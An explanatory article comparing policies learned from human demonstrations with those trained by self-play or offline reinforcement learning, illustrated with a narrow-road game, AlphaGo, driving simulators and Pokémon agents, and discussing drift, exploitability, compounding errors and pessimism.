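# Learning from human demonstrations or from simulation alone: how the training route affects the safety of learned policies

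## What are the two training routes, and how is their safety compared?

Software that acts step by step, such as a self-driving car's controller or a program that plays Go, relies on a *policy*. This is a rule, usually a neural network, that takes in what the system observes and gives a probability to each available action. Engineers produce policies by two main routes. They can train a network to copy what people did in recorded situations, then improve it by trial and error. Or they can start with a random network and train it in a simulator to maximise a score, without human examples and often against copies of itself.

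The training route may affect safety as well as performance. A policy first trained to imitate people may keep their unwritten habits and their mistakes. A policy trained in simulation alone may find better solutions, or solutions that work only with copies of itself. Researchers can compare the policies by how far their behaviour departs from human norms, how easily an opponent can exploit them, and how well people can predict them.

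### One encounter on a narrow road

Two cars approach each other on a road too narrow for both. Each can stay in the middle or pull over onto the verge. If both pull over, they pass slowly and safely. If only one does, the other drives straight through. If neither does, they crash. The scores below come from the game of Chicken in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The first score in each cell is this car's.

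| | Other car pulls over | Other car holds |
|---|---|---|
| This car pulls over | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| This car holds | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Such scores are called *rewards*, numbers a learner receives for its actions. A *simulator* is a program that calculates what happens next, and the resulting reward, when the cars in it act.

Suppose that in 100 recorded encounters of this kind, human drivers pulled over 80 times and held 20 times. *Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to predict the recorded action in each recorded situation, without using the rewards. It minimises the sum of −log π(a | o) over the records, where π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gives to action a after observation o. This sum is smallest when the policy matches the human frequencies, so the clone pulls over with probability 0.8 and holds with probability 0.2.

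In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the learner tries actions, observes the rewards, and makes the actions with higher rewards more probable. Against drivers who pull over four times in five, the average reward is 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 for holding and 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 for pulling over, so a learner that meets only such drivers ends up holding every time.

*Offline RL* has the same goal, but the learner cannot practice. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the problem as finding a high-reward policy entirely from a fixed set of recorded experience, with no chance to collect more. Given the 100 records and their outcomes, an offline learner could calculate the same two averages and also choose holding, but it could not test that policy to see whether other drivers keep pulling over.

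In *self-play* the other car learns too. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as training in which an agent interacts with copies or past versions of itself. Suppose every car runs the same policy, nothing the cars observe distinguishes one from the other, and they start from the human habit of holding 20% of the time. Holding scores slightly more at first, so training makes it more frequent, which also makes it riskier. The policy stops changing when cars hold one time in three, because both actions then score 4.67 on average. The cars now crash in one encounter out of nine, compared with one in 25 for the human drivers, and the average score has dropped from 5.28 to 4.67, although every training step moved each car towards the action that gave it the higher score.

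That resting point is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In symbols, uᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*) for every player i and every alternative πᵢ, where uᵢ is the player's expected score and π₋ᵢ* is everyone else's policies. Murphy lists two more equilibria for the same game: one car always holds and the other always pulls over, or the reverse. Drivers who can tell the cars apart can reach one of these with a *convention*, such as priority for the car going uphill. Priority for the car going downhill would work equally well if everyone followed it, so the rewards alone don't determine which convention to use.

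Go does not have this problem because it is a two-player *zero-sum* game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Every equilibrium of such a game gives a player the same expected result, so it hardly matters which one self-play finds. Driving is a *mixed-motive* game, in which drivers have their own destinations but all want to avoid a crash and must partly coordinate. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that in this setting a self-taught policy can settle on a strategy that is effective but incompatible with human partners.

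### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Two Go programs from DeepMind are the usual examples of the two routes. AlphaGo's training, described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), began with behaviour cloning. The team trained a network on 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, until it picked the expert's move in 57.0% of positions held back for testing. They then copied its weights into a second network, which played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself for a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After this training, the second network beat the first in more than 80% of their games. The full program added a network that estimates who is winning and a tree search that looks ahead through many possible continuations. It defeated the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil.

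In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero without human games, as described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It started from random weights and played only against itself. Before each move, it ran a tree search of 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by its network, and the search usually found better moves than the network alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's move probabilities more closely and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network guided the next round of searches. After 4.9 million games, played in about three days, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0.

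That score is a poor measure of what human data is worth, because much else had changed. AlphaGo Zero took only the stones on the board as input, used one network instead of two, and dropped the fast random playouts from its search. When the team tested the network designs separately, a newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo rating scale, and merging the two networks added about 600 more. A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning three games in four. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it shared the newer algorithm and architecture, though it used human data and hand-built input features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11, but the two programs still differed in their input features as well as their training data.

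Go also suits the simulator-only route unusually well, because its rules define a perfect simulator and winning is the only objective. In driving, by contrast, a simulator only approximates real streets, and an objective such as "arrive without crashing" leaves out most of what people expect of a driver.

### Recipes between the two

Most current work on driving falls somewhere between these examples, and the recipes differ mainly in where the human data enters.

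Some systems use human data only as a starting point. In AlphaGo, for example, no term in the later training held the network to human play. Murphy describes a similar sequence in Cicero, a program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, whose developers trained its first policy and its language model on human games and then refined them with self-play. Some language-model systems also belong in this group despite their names. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes Absolute Zero and R-Zero, in which a model invents problems and learns to solve them with no human-written tasks. The "zero" refers only to tasks, since both systems begin from a base model that has already learned from a vast amount of human text.

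A second option keeps the human data in force throughout training, as a penalty. The developers clone a policy from people, freeze it as an *anchor policy*, and charge the learner for departing from it. The usual measure of departure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares two sets of probabilities and equals zero only when they are identical. For a learner π and an anchor τ it is

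D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) × ln( π(a) / τ(a) ),

summed over the actions a. On the narrow road, the human anchor pulls over with probability 0.8 and holds with 0.2, and the self-play policy has 2/3 and 1/3. The divergence is 2/3 × ln(0.667/0.8) + 1/3 × ln(0.333/0.2), or about 0.05. A policy that holds 99% of the time scores 1.54.

The order of the two policies matters. With the learner first, even a car that never pulls over scores only ln 5, about 1.61. With the anchor first, the score grows without limit as the probability of pulling over shrinks to zero, so the penalty is largest when the learner drops something that people often do. Cornelisse and colleagues put the anchor first, and their training loss is the ordinary RL loss plus λ × D(τ ‖ π), averaged over the situations that the learner reaches. When λ is zero, the anchor has no influence, and when λ is very high, the learner can do little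 except copy the anchor. They fitted one of their anchors to 30 minutes of human driving and combined it with 20 billion simulated steps, or roughly 63 years of experience.

Human data can also shape the reward. In *SPACeR* (2025), a large model trained on recorded traffic scores how human-like the learner's driving is during self-play, and the learner receives that score along with its other rewards.

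Recordings can also supply the other road users. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies among replayed human-driven cars, which follow their logged paths whatever the learner does. These policies caused collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of test scenarios when the other cars were replays, but in 0.8–1.2% when copies of the same policy drove all the cars. The narrow-road example roughly illustrates why. Always holding is the best response to people who mostly pull over, but it is disastrous when both cars do it.

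Some policies trained in simulation use human driving data only to set up the scenarios. In the version of the Cornelisse experiment without an anchor, the road maps, starting positions and destinations come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic, but the policy never trains on what a human driver did. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports on policies that learned from a map of the Estonian city of Tartu with no human driving data. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, went further and placed cars at random on eight synthetic maps. Even without demonstrations, human norms can shape a policy because people choose its reward. In this case, they included penalties for running red lights and stop signs, and incentives to stay centred and aligned in the lane.

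*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained without human trajectories to show what self-play can do alone, but it expects the most capable real-world policies to learn from both.

### Measuring drift, exploitability and predictability

*Drift* is the growth, during training, of the gap between a policy's behaviour and human behaviour in the same situations. The term best fits policies trained by imitation and then RL, because their gap starts small. A policy trained only in simulation starts out acting randomly, so its gap starts large, and training may narrow it before widening it again. For these policies, the useful measure is the gap at the end of training.

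Researchers measure the gap in several ways. The simplest is prediction accuracy, the share of recorded situations in which the policy's most probable action is the one the person took. KL divergence compares the probabilities of all actions, so it also reflects changes in how often the policy does something rare. Both measures can miss problems if the test uses only situations that people got into. In a *closed-loop* test, the policy's actions determine which situations it faces next, so small departures from human behaviour can add up. For driving, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge scores the realism of closed-loop behaviour by comparing its statistics with those of recorded traffic.

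A policy can play less like people and still play better. Reinforcement learning (RL) moved AlphaGo's policy network away from the human play it had first learned to imitate, and the network won more games. AlphaGo Zero also beat a network of the same design that was better at predicting human moves. Inside AlphaGo's tree search, however, the weaker imitation-trained network worked better than the stronger RL-trained one. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on a single best one.

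The most realistic driving policy is not necessarily the safest. The Cornelisse tests measured realism and how often each policy caused collisions among replayed human traffic. A pure imitation model trained on the full Waymo data had the highest realism score, 0.755, and caused collisions in 1.6% of scenarios. Self-play with the 30-minute anchor scored 0.725 and caused collisions in 0.7%, while self-play without an anchor scored 0.680 and caused them in 2.1%. The replayed cars cannot brake or swerve in response, so these rates are only a proxy for collision rates among human drivers.

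*Exploitability* is how much more an opponent trained specifically against a fixed policy can gain than it would against optimal play. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it using a policy's worst-case return against any adversary. In a zero-sum game, the sum of both players' exploitability is zero at a Nash equilibrium. For example, suppose a rock-paper-scissors player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1. An opponent who always throws paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25. Against optimal play, which throws each move a third of the time, that opponent would average zero, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. If people threw rock that often, a perfect clone of them would have no drift but an exploitability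 of 0.25, and the optimal policy would count as less human.

In larger games nobody can compute the worst case, so researchers freeze the policy, train an attacker against it and report how often the attacker wins. This gives a lower bound on the policy's vulnerability, because a better attacker might win more often. In mixed-motive games, different equilibria can give a player different payoffs, so there is no single optimal result to compare against. Researchers can still test whether a trained opponent learns to take advantage of the policy, as a car that always refuses to yield takes advantage of one that always pulls over.

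A policy can play very well against the opponent it trained with and still lose to another. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent trained only against one fixed baseline beat that baseline by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1, but lost 14.3 to 0.7 to an identically configured agent trained with self-play. The experiment changed the training opponents and used no human demonstrations, so it provides evidence about one part of the simulator-only route but not about how the two routes compare.

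*Predictability* is how well people, or models built for the purpose, can forecast what the policy will do, measured by how often they correctly predict its next action in a given situation. *SPACeR* warns that policies which maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. However, a human-like policy can also be unpredictable, because people are themselves hard to forecast. AlphaGo's clone was the most accurate predictor of expert Go moves of its day and still missed 43% of them, so it would have mispredicted a policy that played exactly as those experts did just as often.

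On the narrow road, the best forecast for a human-like car is "pulls over", and it is right 80% of the time. A car that always holds drives very differently from a human, but anyone who has watched it for a while can forecast it perfectly. A driver who meets it for the first time and expects a person will usually be wrong, so a predictability score depends on what the forecaster has already seen. It also depends on what is being forecast, since someone who cannot guess AlphaGo Zero's next move can still safely predict that it will win. Predictability can also be a weakness. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws rock is the easiest to forecast and the easiest to beat, while one who picks each move at random with equal probability cannot be forecast better than chance or exploited.

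## What can a policy learn safely from recorded data alone?

A driving policy that learns only from recorded data can be trained without crashing a car. The risk comes when the policy starts to act, because its actions can lead to situations the records don't cover. Behaviour cloning's only protection against this is to copy the recorded actions well. Offline reinforcement learning (RL) also uses the recorded rewards, and it needs an explicit safeguard because the learned policy otherwise tends to choose actions that are absent from the records.

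### How small errors compound

Suppose a driving policy trained to imitate people picks the wrong action once in 1,000 decisions when tested in situations that human drivers met. After a wrong action, the car is slightly off the line that people drive. The policy has few training examples from there, so it is more likely to err again, and the next error takes the car further from the situations in its training data.

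Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a bound on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate and then improve on. Let T be the number of decisions in a run and ε the clone's average error rate in the situations that the expert visits. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost of a run. For a clone π and an expert π*,

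J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT².

Until its first mistake, the clone has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in familiar situations and the rate ε applies. The chance that it makes a mistake during the run is therefore at most εT. After that mistake, nobody knows how the clone will behave, so the worst case is a cost of 1 on every remaining step, or at most T in total. Multiplying this total by the chance of a mistake gives a bound of εT².

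With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the chance of a first mistake is at most 0.1 and its cost at most 100, so the expected extra cost is at most 10. That figure assumes that mistakes come at the start. If they are equally likely at every step, many come late, when fewer steps remain, and the figure falls to about 5. In both cases, doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the expected extra cost.

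The bound on the extra cost can be much smaller if an expert labels the situations that the clone itself reaches. ε then measures the clone's error rate in those situations, and 100 decisions produce 0.1 mistakes on average. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uεT, which is 0.1 when u is 1, a hundredth of the earlier figure. This gain depends on mistakes being recoverable. On a cliff edge, a single wrong step can add cost for the rest of the run, so u is as large as T and the bound returns to 10.

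Ross and colleagues built *DAgger* (Dataset Aggregation) on this idea. It trains a clone on the expert's runs, lets the clone act, and records the situations it reaches. The expert then gives the right action for each one. DAgger adds these answers to the dataset, trains a new clone on all the data so far, and repeats.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A person supplied the steering, and the clone was a simple linear controller that read a 25-by-19-pixel image. Adding more laps of human driving did not improve the plain clone, because the laps were nearly alike and the controller could not learn from them how to recover. With DAgger, at about 1,000 labelled decisions per round, the kart stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, where a planning program served as the expert, the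 plain clone often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before it reached them, so the data contained no examples of getting free.

DAgger, however, needs more than recorded data. The unfinished policy has to act, and an expert has to say what it should have done in every bad situation it gets into. For a car, that means putting people in the dangerous situations that using recorded data was meant to avoid.

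### When the length of the run stops mattering, and when it matters more

For years the εT² bound was the standard argument against plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that it is often too gloomy. The older argument multiplies an error rate per decision by the worst that can follow each error. Foster and colleagues instead consider whole runs, and bound the probability that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in a run. If the clone minimises the sum of −log π(a | o), as on the narrow road, and n is the number of demonstrated runs, this probability shrinks in proportion to 1/n with no factor for the length of the run. A run that goes wrong can lose at most R, the largest total reward available. Writing J now for expected total reward, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

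J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of different policies that the learner could have chosen.

In a game where the only reward is 1 for a win, R is 1 and the loss doesn't grow with the length of the game. If every step can give a reward of up to 1, then R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to T, a rate people had thought only methods like DAgger could reach. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *BeamRider*, both with experts trained by RL, the gap between the clone and the expert stayed level or shrank slightly as the runs got longer.

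The result depends on conditions, some of which fit human data badly. The learner's network must be able to represent the expert's policy, which the linear kart controller probably could not. The learner must use the same network weights at every step, as most current systems do; if it learns a separate policy for each step, the extra factor of T comes back. The expert must be deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same situation. The drivers on the narrow road don't meet this condition, because they pull over 80 times in 100. For such experts, with rewards at every step, Foster and colleagues show that the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T², and that in the worst case asking the expert for more labels does not help. They recover the milder rate if a single unusual action rarely matters much.

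Continuous actions are harder to clone. A clone can match a Go move exactly, but it will almost never reproduce a steering angle to the last decimal, so the probability of an exact match isn't a useful measure of its accuracy. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the run. For example, an error that grows by 20% a step is about 83 million times larger after 100 steps, if nothing stops it first. Their theorem covers stable systems, where disturbances die away by themselves, and smooth, deterministic experts. It applies to every method that learns from expert data alone and produces a similarly simple policy, including offline RL.

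The proof uses two systems that produce nearly the same demonstrations but need different corrections. Each expert keeps its own system steady but would destabilise the other, and the data don't show which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. Any smooth policy that does imitate the expert will destabilise one of them. In a simulation of such a system, random inputs and no input both produced larger errors than the cloned policies at first, but smaller errors in the end.

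Two common techniques in modern robotics help. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy chooses several actions at once, four or eight in these experiments, and carries them out before using a new observation. The other is the *diffusion policy*, which generates each action by refining random noise, so its output does not have to be a smooth, single-valued function of its observations. Plain cloning also works if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the ideal path and the expert's corrections keep the system stable. The exponential result describes a worst case, and the walking robot in Foster's experiments, which also has continuous actions, showed no exponential growth in error. Still, the result gives a mathematical reason why flawless and nearly identical demonstrations can make poor training data, as the kart laps suggested.

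### Copying the wrong cause

More data of the same kind does not fix every failure. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe two cloned drivers with the same network. One receives images of the road and dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. Because the light and braking coincide almost perfectly in the records, the first clone learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded actions very well but fails on the road, because the light stays off until somebody brakes. De Haan et al. call this *causal misidentification*, though later papers mostly use *causal confusion*.

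De Haan and colleagues tested whether extra information can make a cloned policy perform worse. In standard control tasks and Atari games, they let the clone see its own previous action. Comparison clones saw random noise in its place or the unchanged image. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. The clones that saw their previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In *Pong*, the clone with this extra information predicted held-out expert moves more accurately but scored worse when it played.

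Wang and others trained policies to imitate human driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Policies that could see the car's past positions predicted human driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 0.834 against 0.989. But they drove only a little over half as far as the policies without that history, and needed a human to intervene more than twice as often. A developer who relied on prediction accuracy would have chosen the worse driver, which is a serious problem when recorded data is all there is to test on.

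De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off, then find the right subset by asking an expert or by running the candidates in the environment. Both methods need more than recorded data. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) can use recorded data alone because it addresses only one version of the problem, the *copycat* policy that repeats its previous action. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the human demonstrator was looking to train the clone to attend to the same things.

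According to a review in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), nobody has shown that a fix for one form of the problem transfers to another, and the only general remedy is to query an expert, as in DAgger, which is expensive. The review's examples include cloned driving policies that learn from the speed reading that a stopped car stays stopped, and general-purpose robot policies that tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. Researchers still disagree about whether such failures come from mistaking correlations for causes or simply from the shift to unfamiliar situations.

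Even a clone with none of these faults copies its demonstrators' mistakes. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, bound a clone's shortfall from optimal behaviour by roughly

(C − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N,

leaving out logarithmic factors. N is the number of recorded decisions, |S| the number of possible situations, and H the effective length of the task. C compares how often an optimal policy would take each action in each situation with how often the records contain it, and equals 1 when the records are themselves optimal. Collecting more data shrinks the second term towards zero and leaves the first untouched. On the narrow road, a clone holds 20% of the time whether it has seen 100 encounters or a million.

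### Why offline RL has to be pessimistic

Offline RL can do better than its demonstrators because the records also contain rewards. Most methods learn a *value* Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and acting well from then on. They start from a guess and update it with each recorded step:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the situation that followed, γ is a discount slightly below 1, and the maximum runs over every action a′ the learner could take next.

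The maximum causes the trouble because the network gives a value to every action, including those that nobody took in situation s′. The values for those actions are only guesses. Some are too high, and the maximum selects the highest. The update then passes that error back to earlier situations. A learner that could practise would try the overrated action, get a poor reward and lower its estimate, but an offline learner cannot try the action.

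Suppose a car on the narrow road could also reverse to a passing place, which no recorded driver did. If the network estimates the value of reversing at 7 when the true value is 3, the learner will choose reversing over holding (5.6) and pulling over (5.2).

*Pessimism* corrects this by lowering the value of anything that the records cover thinly. Kumar and colleagues analyse a method that subtracts a penalty b(s, a) in every update:

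Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) − b(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′),

where r and P are the average reward and the frequency of each next situation in the records. The penalty shrinks as the number of recorded examples n(s, a) grows, roughly like c/√n, and the formula treats a count of zero as one. With c = 4, the penalty is 0.45 for pulling over (80 records), 0.89 for holding (20 records) and 4 for reversing. The adjusted values are 4.75, 4.71 and 3, so the learner pulls over. With c = 1 it would still avoid reversing, at 6, only if the guess had been lower, and between the two recorded actions it would hold. How strongly the penalty binds the learner to common human behaviour is thus a setting that somebody has to choose.

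*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL), a widely used algorithm, gets a similar effect without counting. It builds the penalty into the training of the value network, so that the estimates are deliberately low.

Another approach leaves the values alone and adds a cloning term to the policy's own objective. Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, write the general form as a loss to minimise, averaged over the records:

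−w(h, a) × log π(a | h) − λ × (average of Q(h, a′) over actions a′ drawn from π).

The history h is everything the policy has seen so far. The first term rewards copying the recorded action a, with weight w. The second pushes the policy towards actions with high estimated value, which is risky because those actions may not be in the data. Setting w = 1 and λ = 0 gives plain cloning. TD3+BC, an algorithm by Fujimoto and Gu, also combines a cloning term with a value term. Another version sets λ = 0, and sets w = 1 only when the recorded action looks better than the policy's average choice. The policy then copies people selectively, and no update pushes it towards an unrecorded action because of a high estimated value.

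### When does offline RL beat cloning?

Kumar and colleagues prove that when the demonstrations are perfect and new runs start where the recorded ones did, no offline method can improve on cloning in the worst case, because all the loss comes from situations missing from the data. Offline RL has an advantage when only a few moments are critical. For example, a robot hand can approach a cup along many paths, and only the grasp itself requires precision. Cloning uses the data to learn which path the demonstrator happened to take, whereas offline RL can learn from the rewards that many paths work. Offline RL also has an advantage when new runs start from different places, or when the data contains failures and recoveries.

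Kumar and colleagues compared cloning with CQL on simulated tasks, averaging three training runs of each. Their figures are success rates:

| Task and source of demonstrations | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp, scripted | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open and grasp, scripted | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open and grasp, scripted | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
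| Hammer, human | 71.0% | 62.5% | 78.1% | – |
| Door, human | 86.3% | 70.3% | 79.1% | – |
| Pen, human | 73.0% | 64.0% | 74.1% | – |

Offline RL was tuned using only the recorded data, while the cloning results come from the best version found during training, which favours cloning. The largest gains came from replacing expert demonstrations with the same amount of data from a clumsier script that sometimes failed. This fits the theory of compounding error, because failed attempts provide data on what happens off the ideal path. On the three tasks with human demonstrators, the differences were small, and each method did better on some tasks. Without careful tuning, offline RL was worse on all three.

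The Pokémon study is a larger test on human data. Competitive Pokémon is a two-player game with hidden information, and both players usually choose their moves at the same time. The website Pokémon Showdown keeps public replays recorded from a spectator's viewpoint. Grigsby and colleagues reconstructed what each player could have seen in more than 475,000 battles, producing about 950,000 sequences and 38 million decisions by players of all skill levels. They then trained networks of up to 200 million parameters on these sequences, using cloning or versions of the objective above.

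The data and network design stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the training objective. Against a strong smaller clone, the offline RL agents did significantly better than the pure clones, and the version of RL made little difference. The training objective made no significant difference against simple scripted opponents. The largest RL agent then played anonymously against people on the public ladder. Its estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent ranged from 41% to 58% across the four generations of the game it played.

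Adding artificial battles raised this to between 64% and 80%, which put the best agent in the top tenth of active players. The researchers had their agents play each other with deliberately odd teams, so that a policy facing a normal team would have no reason to expect an artificial opponent. A second batch of self-play battles, with realistic teams, worked less well. The resulting agent became much better at beating its predecessor but improved only inconsistently against people, and replays suggested that it played against people as if they were its predecessor. Both the data and the objective were changed for the best agent, so its gain is weak evidence for the effect of either change alone.

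In long battles, especially against rare teams or uncommon strategies, the agents still sometimes began to make nonsensical moves. Grigsby and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors, a long-standing weakness of cloning.

### Sensible behaviour from the wrong rewards

Pessimism can shape a policy so strongly that the rewards barely matter. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true rewards in standard datasets for simulated robots with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents on the original and altered datasets. The recorded behaviour came from control programs of varying quality, not from people.

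Two of the robots, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, are meant to move forward fast without falling. A run ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. In the medium-quality datasets, the recorded runs lasted 457 steps on average for the hopper and 840 for the walker. Policies cloned from these runs lasted 541 and 895 steps. The table gives the average run length for agents trained with offline reinforcement learning (RL). ATAC (adversarially trained actor critic) is an algorithm with provable pessimism.

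| Robot and algorithm | True reward | All zeros | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ATAC | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Hopper, CQL | 851 | 595 | 447 | 962 |
| Walker, ATAC | 977 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |
| Walker, CQL | 991 | 105 | 87 | 322 |

With ATAC, an agent rewarded for doing the task badly stayed upright longer than one trained with the correct reward. Li and colleagues attribute this to the combination of a pessimistic learner and the data it was trained on. A pessimistic learner treats leaving the data as the worst possible outcome, so it learns behaviour that keeps it within the data for as long as possible, a tendency they call the *survival instinct*. In this data, a robot's record stops when it falls, so the robot can remain among recorded situations for 1,000 steps only by keeping its balance. Cloning, by contrast, copies whatever action was common at each moment,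 even if the recorded run ended in a fall soon afterwards.

They prove more generally that training on the wrong reward gives a nearly optimal policy if the learner is pessimistic enough and if every policy that stays within the data and does well on the wrong reward also does nearly as well on the true one. They call this second condition, a property of the dataset, *positive bias*. The effect disappeared where positive bias was missing. Runs of a third robot, the half-cheetah, cannot end early, so its medium-quality runs all last 1,000 steps whether good or bad. Agents trained on wrong rewards with this data mostly did no better than clones. Datasets that mixed several kinds of behaviour also needed a better reward, because they offered many ways to stay within the data. More varied data, which helped in Kumar's experiments, can therefore weaken the protection against a wrong reward.

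CQL's results in the table collapse for the walker, which is one reason for caution. The experimental method is another. Before training on wrong rewards, the team removed the recorded moments of falling, because otherwise an agent could have fallen over and still stayed within the data. A check with the true reward showed that this step alone did not explain ATAC's long runs. The team also chose how pessimistic each agent should be by testing it against the true reward. A developer who does not know the true reward could not do this and might choose a much worse setting.

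Li and colleagues tested safety more directly, using 16 datasets in which simulated robots and cars incur a cost for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every step with a cost and ran ordinary offline RL on the rest. One offline RL algorithm, ATAC, stayed within the benchmark's cost limit on nine of the 16 tasks. The best specialised safe-RL method for each task, chosen after seeing the results, did so on seven. But on the four circling tasks, ATAC's costs were about three to six times the limit, even though its data contained no unsafe steps.

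### What happens when training goes online

Developers often train a policy offline first, then let it continue learning by trial and error. The policy then loses the protection of learning only from recorded data, sometimes abruptly. In *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, Wang, White and White (2025) tested existing methods for this switch in a range of settings. With many of them, performance either dropped at the start of online training or improved very slowly, in some cases hardly at all. The drop occurs because the agent overwrites what it learned offline as it explores. Their alternative limits exploration according to the agent's measured performance, which greatly reduced the drop and still allowed fast learning.

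*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) splits the result of offline-to-online training into the agent's initial performance, how much of it the agent keeps (*stability*) and how much it adds (*plasticity*). If an agent starts at 60 points, falls to 40 and finishes at 75, the final score alone makes the training look successful, but on a public road the fall to 40 is when people would get hurt. The initial policy from offline RL also does not always outperform the average of the records it learned from. When it doesn't, it is better to preserve the recorded behaviour, for example by penalising the agent for departing from a policy cloned from the records.

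### Where the boundary of the data stops helping

A policy that stays within the recorded data does not act on a network's errors about actions missing from that data, such as an overestimate of the value of reversing down a lane. If the records contain no falls, the policy also has a reason to avoid falling. This protection can be only as good as the behaviour that someone chose to record. Li and colleagues warn that the survival instinct preserves social prejudice in a dataset as well as a robot's balance, and that relabelling the rewards will not easily remove the prejudice. If the data is biased against the behaviour the user wants, even the correct reward may produce the wrong behaviour.

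Recorded data also comes from a particular population at a particular time. The Pokémon agents learned from battles dating back to 2014, on the assumption that the teams and styles of play match today's. Grigsby and colleagues say this assumption is false, though perhaps close enough to the truth for an old game with settled habits. An opponent who noticed that the agents falter against rare teams could exploit this by using one.

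The hardest case is when the policy itself changes the population. Every car on the narrow road can still learn to hold despite pessimism, because the records include holding. A mildly pessimistic learner (c = 1) choosing between the two recorded actions values holding at 5.38 and pulling over at 5.09, so it always holds. Its estimates are accurate only while the other cars still drive as people do.

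## Does reinforcement learning after imitation keep the human behaviour?

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually keeps human habits that reduce reward only slightly and removes those that reduce it a lot. The threshold for removal depends on whether training only starts from a cloned policy or also penalises the learner for departing from it. The penalty is larger for actions the cloned policy rarely takes, but it grows slowly as those actions become rarer, so a large enough reward, or a large enough error in the reward, can outweigh it.

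### A human start and a lasting penalty

Starting RL from a clone of human behaviour determines what the learner tries first. RL can strengthen only the actions that the learner takes, so a policy that never chops down a tree cannot learn what wood is good for. But the starting point does not keep the policy close to the clone during training. A KL penalty towards the frozen clone does, because it applies at every training step. AlphaGo started from a clone of human play but did not use this penalty. Cornelisse and colleagues used the penalty to train driving policies from random weights.

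*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) tested reinforcement learning (RL) after imitation in the video game *Minecraft*. The team first trained a policy to imitate human players in about 70,000 hours of online videos, using a second network to infer the key presses and mouse movements that the videos don't show. They then trained the policy with RL, rewarding it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. A skilled player usually needs more than 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to make the pickaxe, but the policy had 10 minutes.

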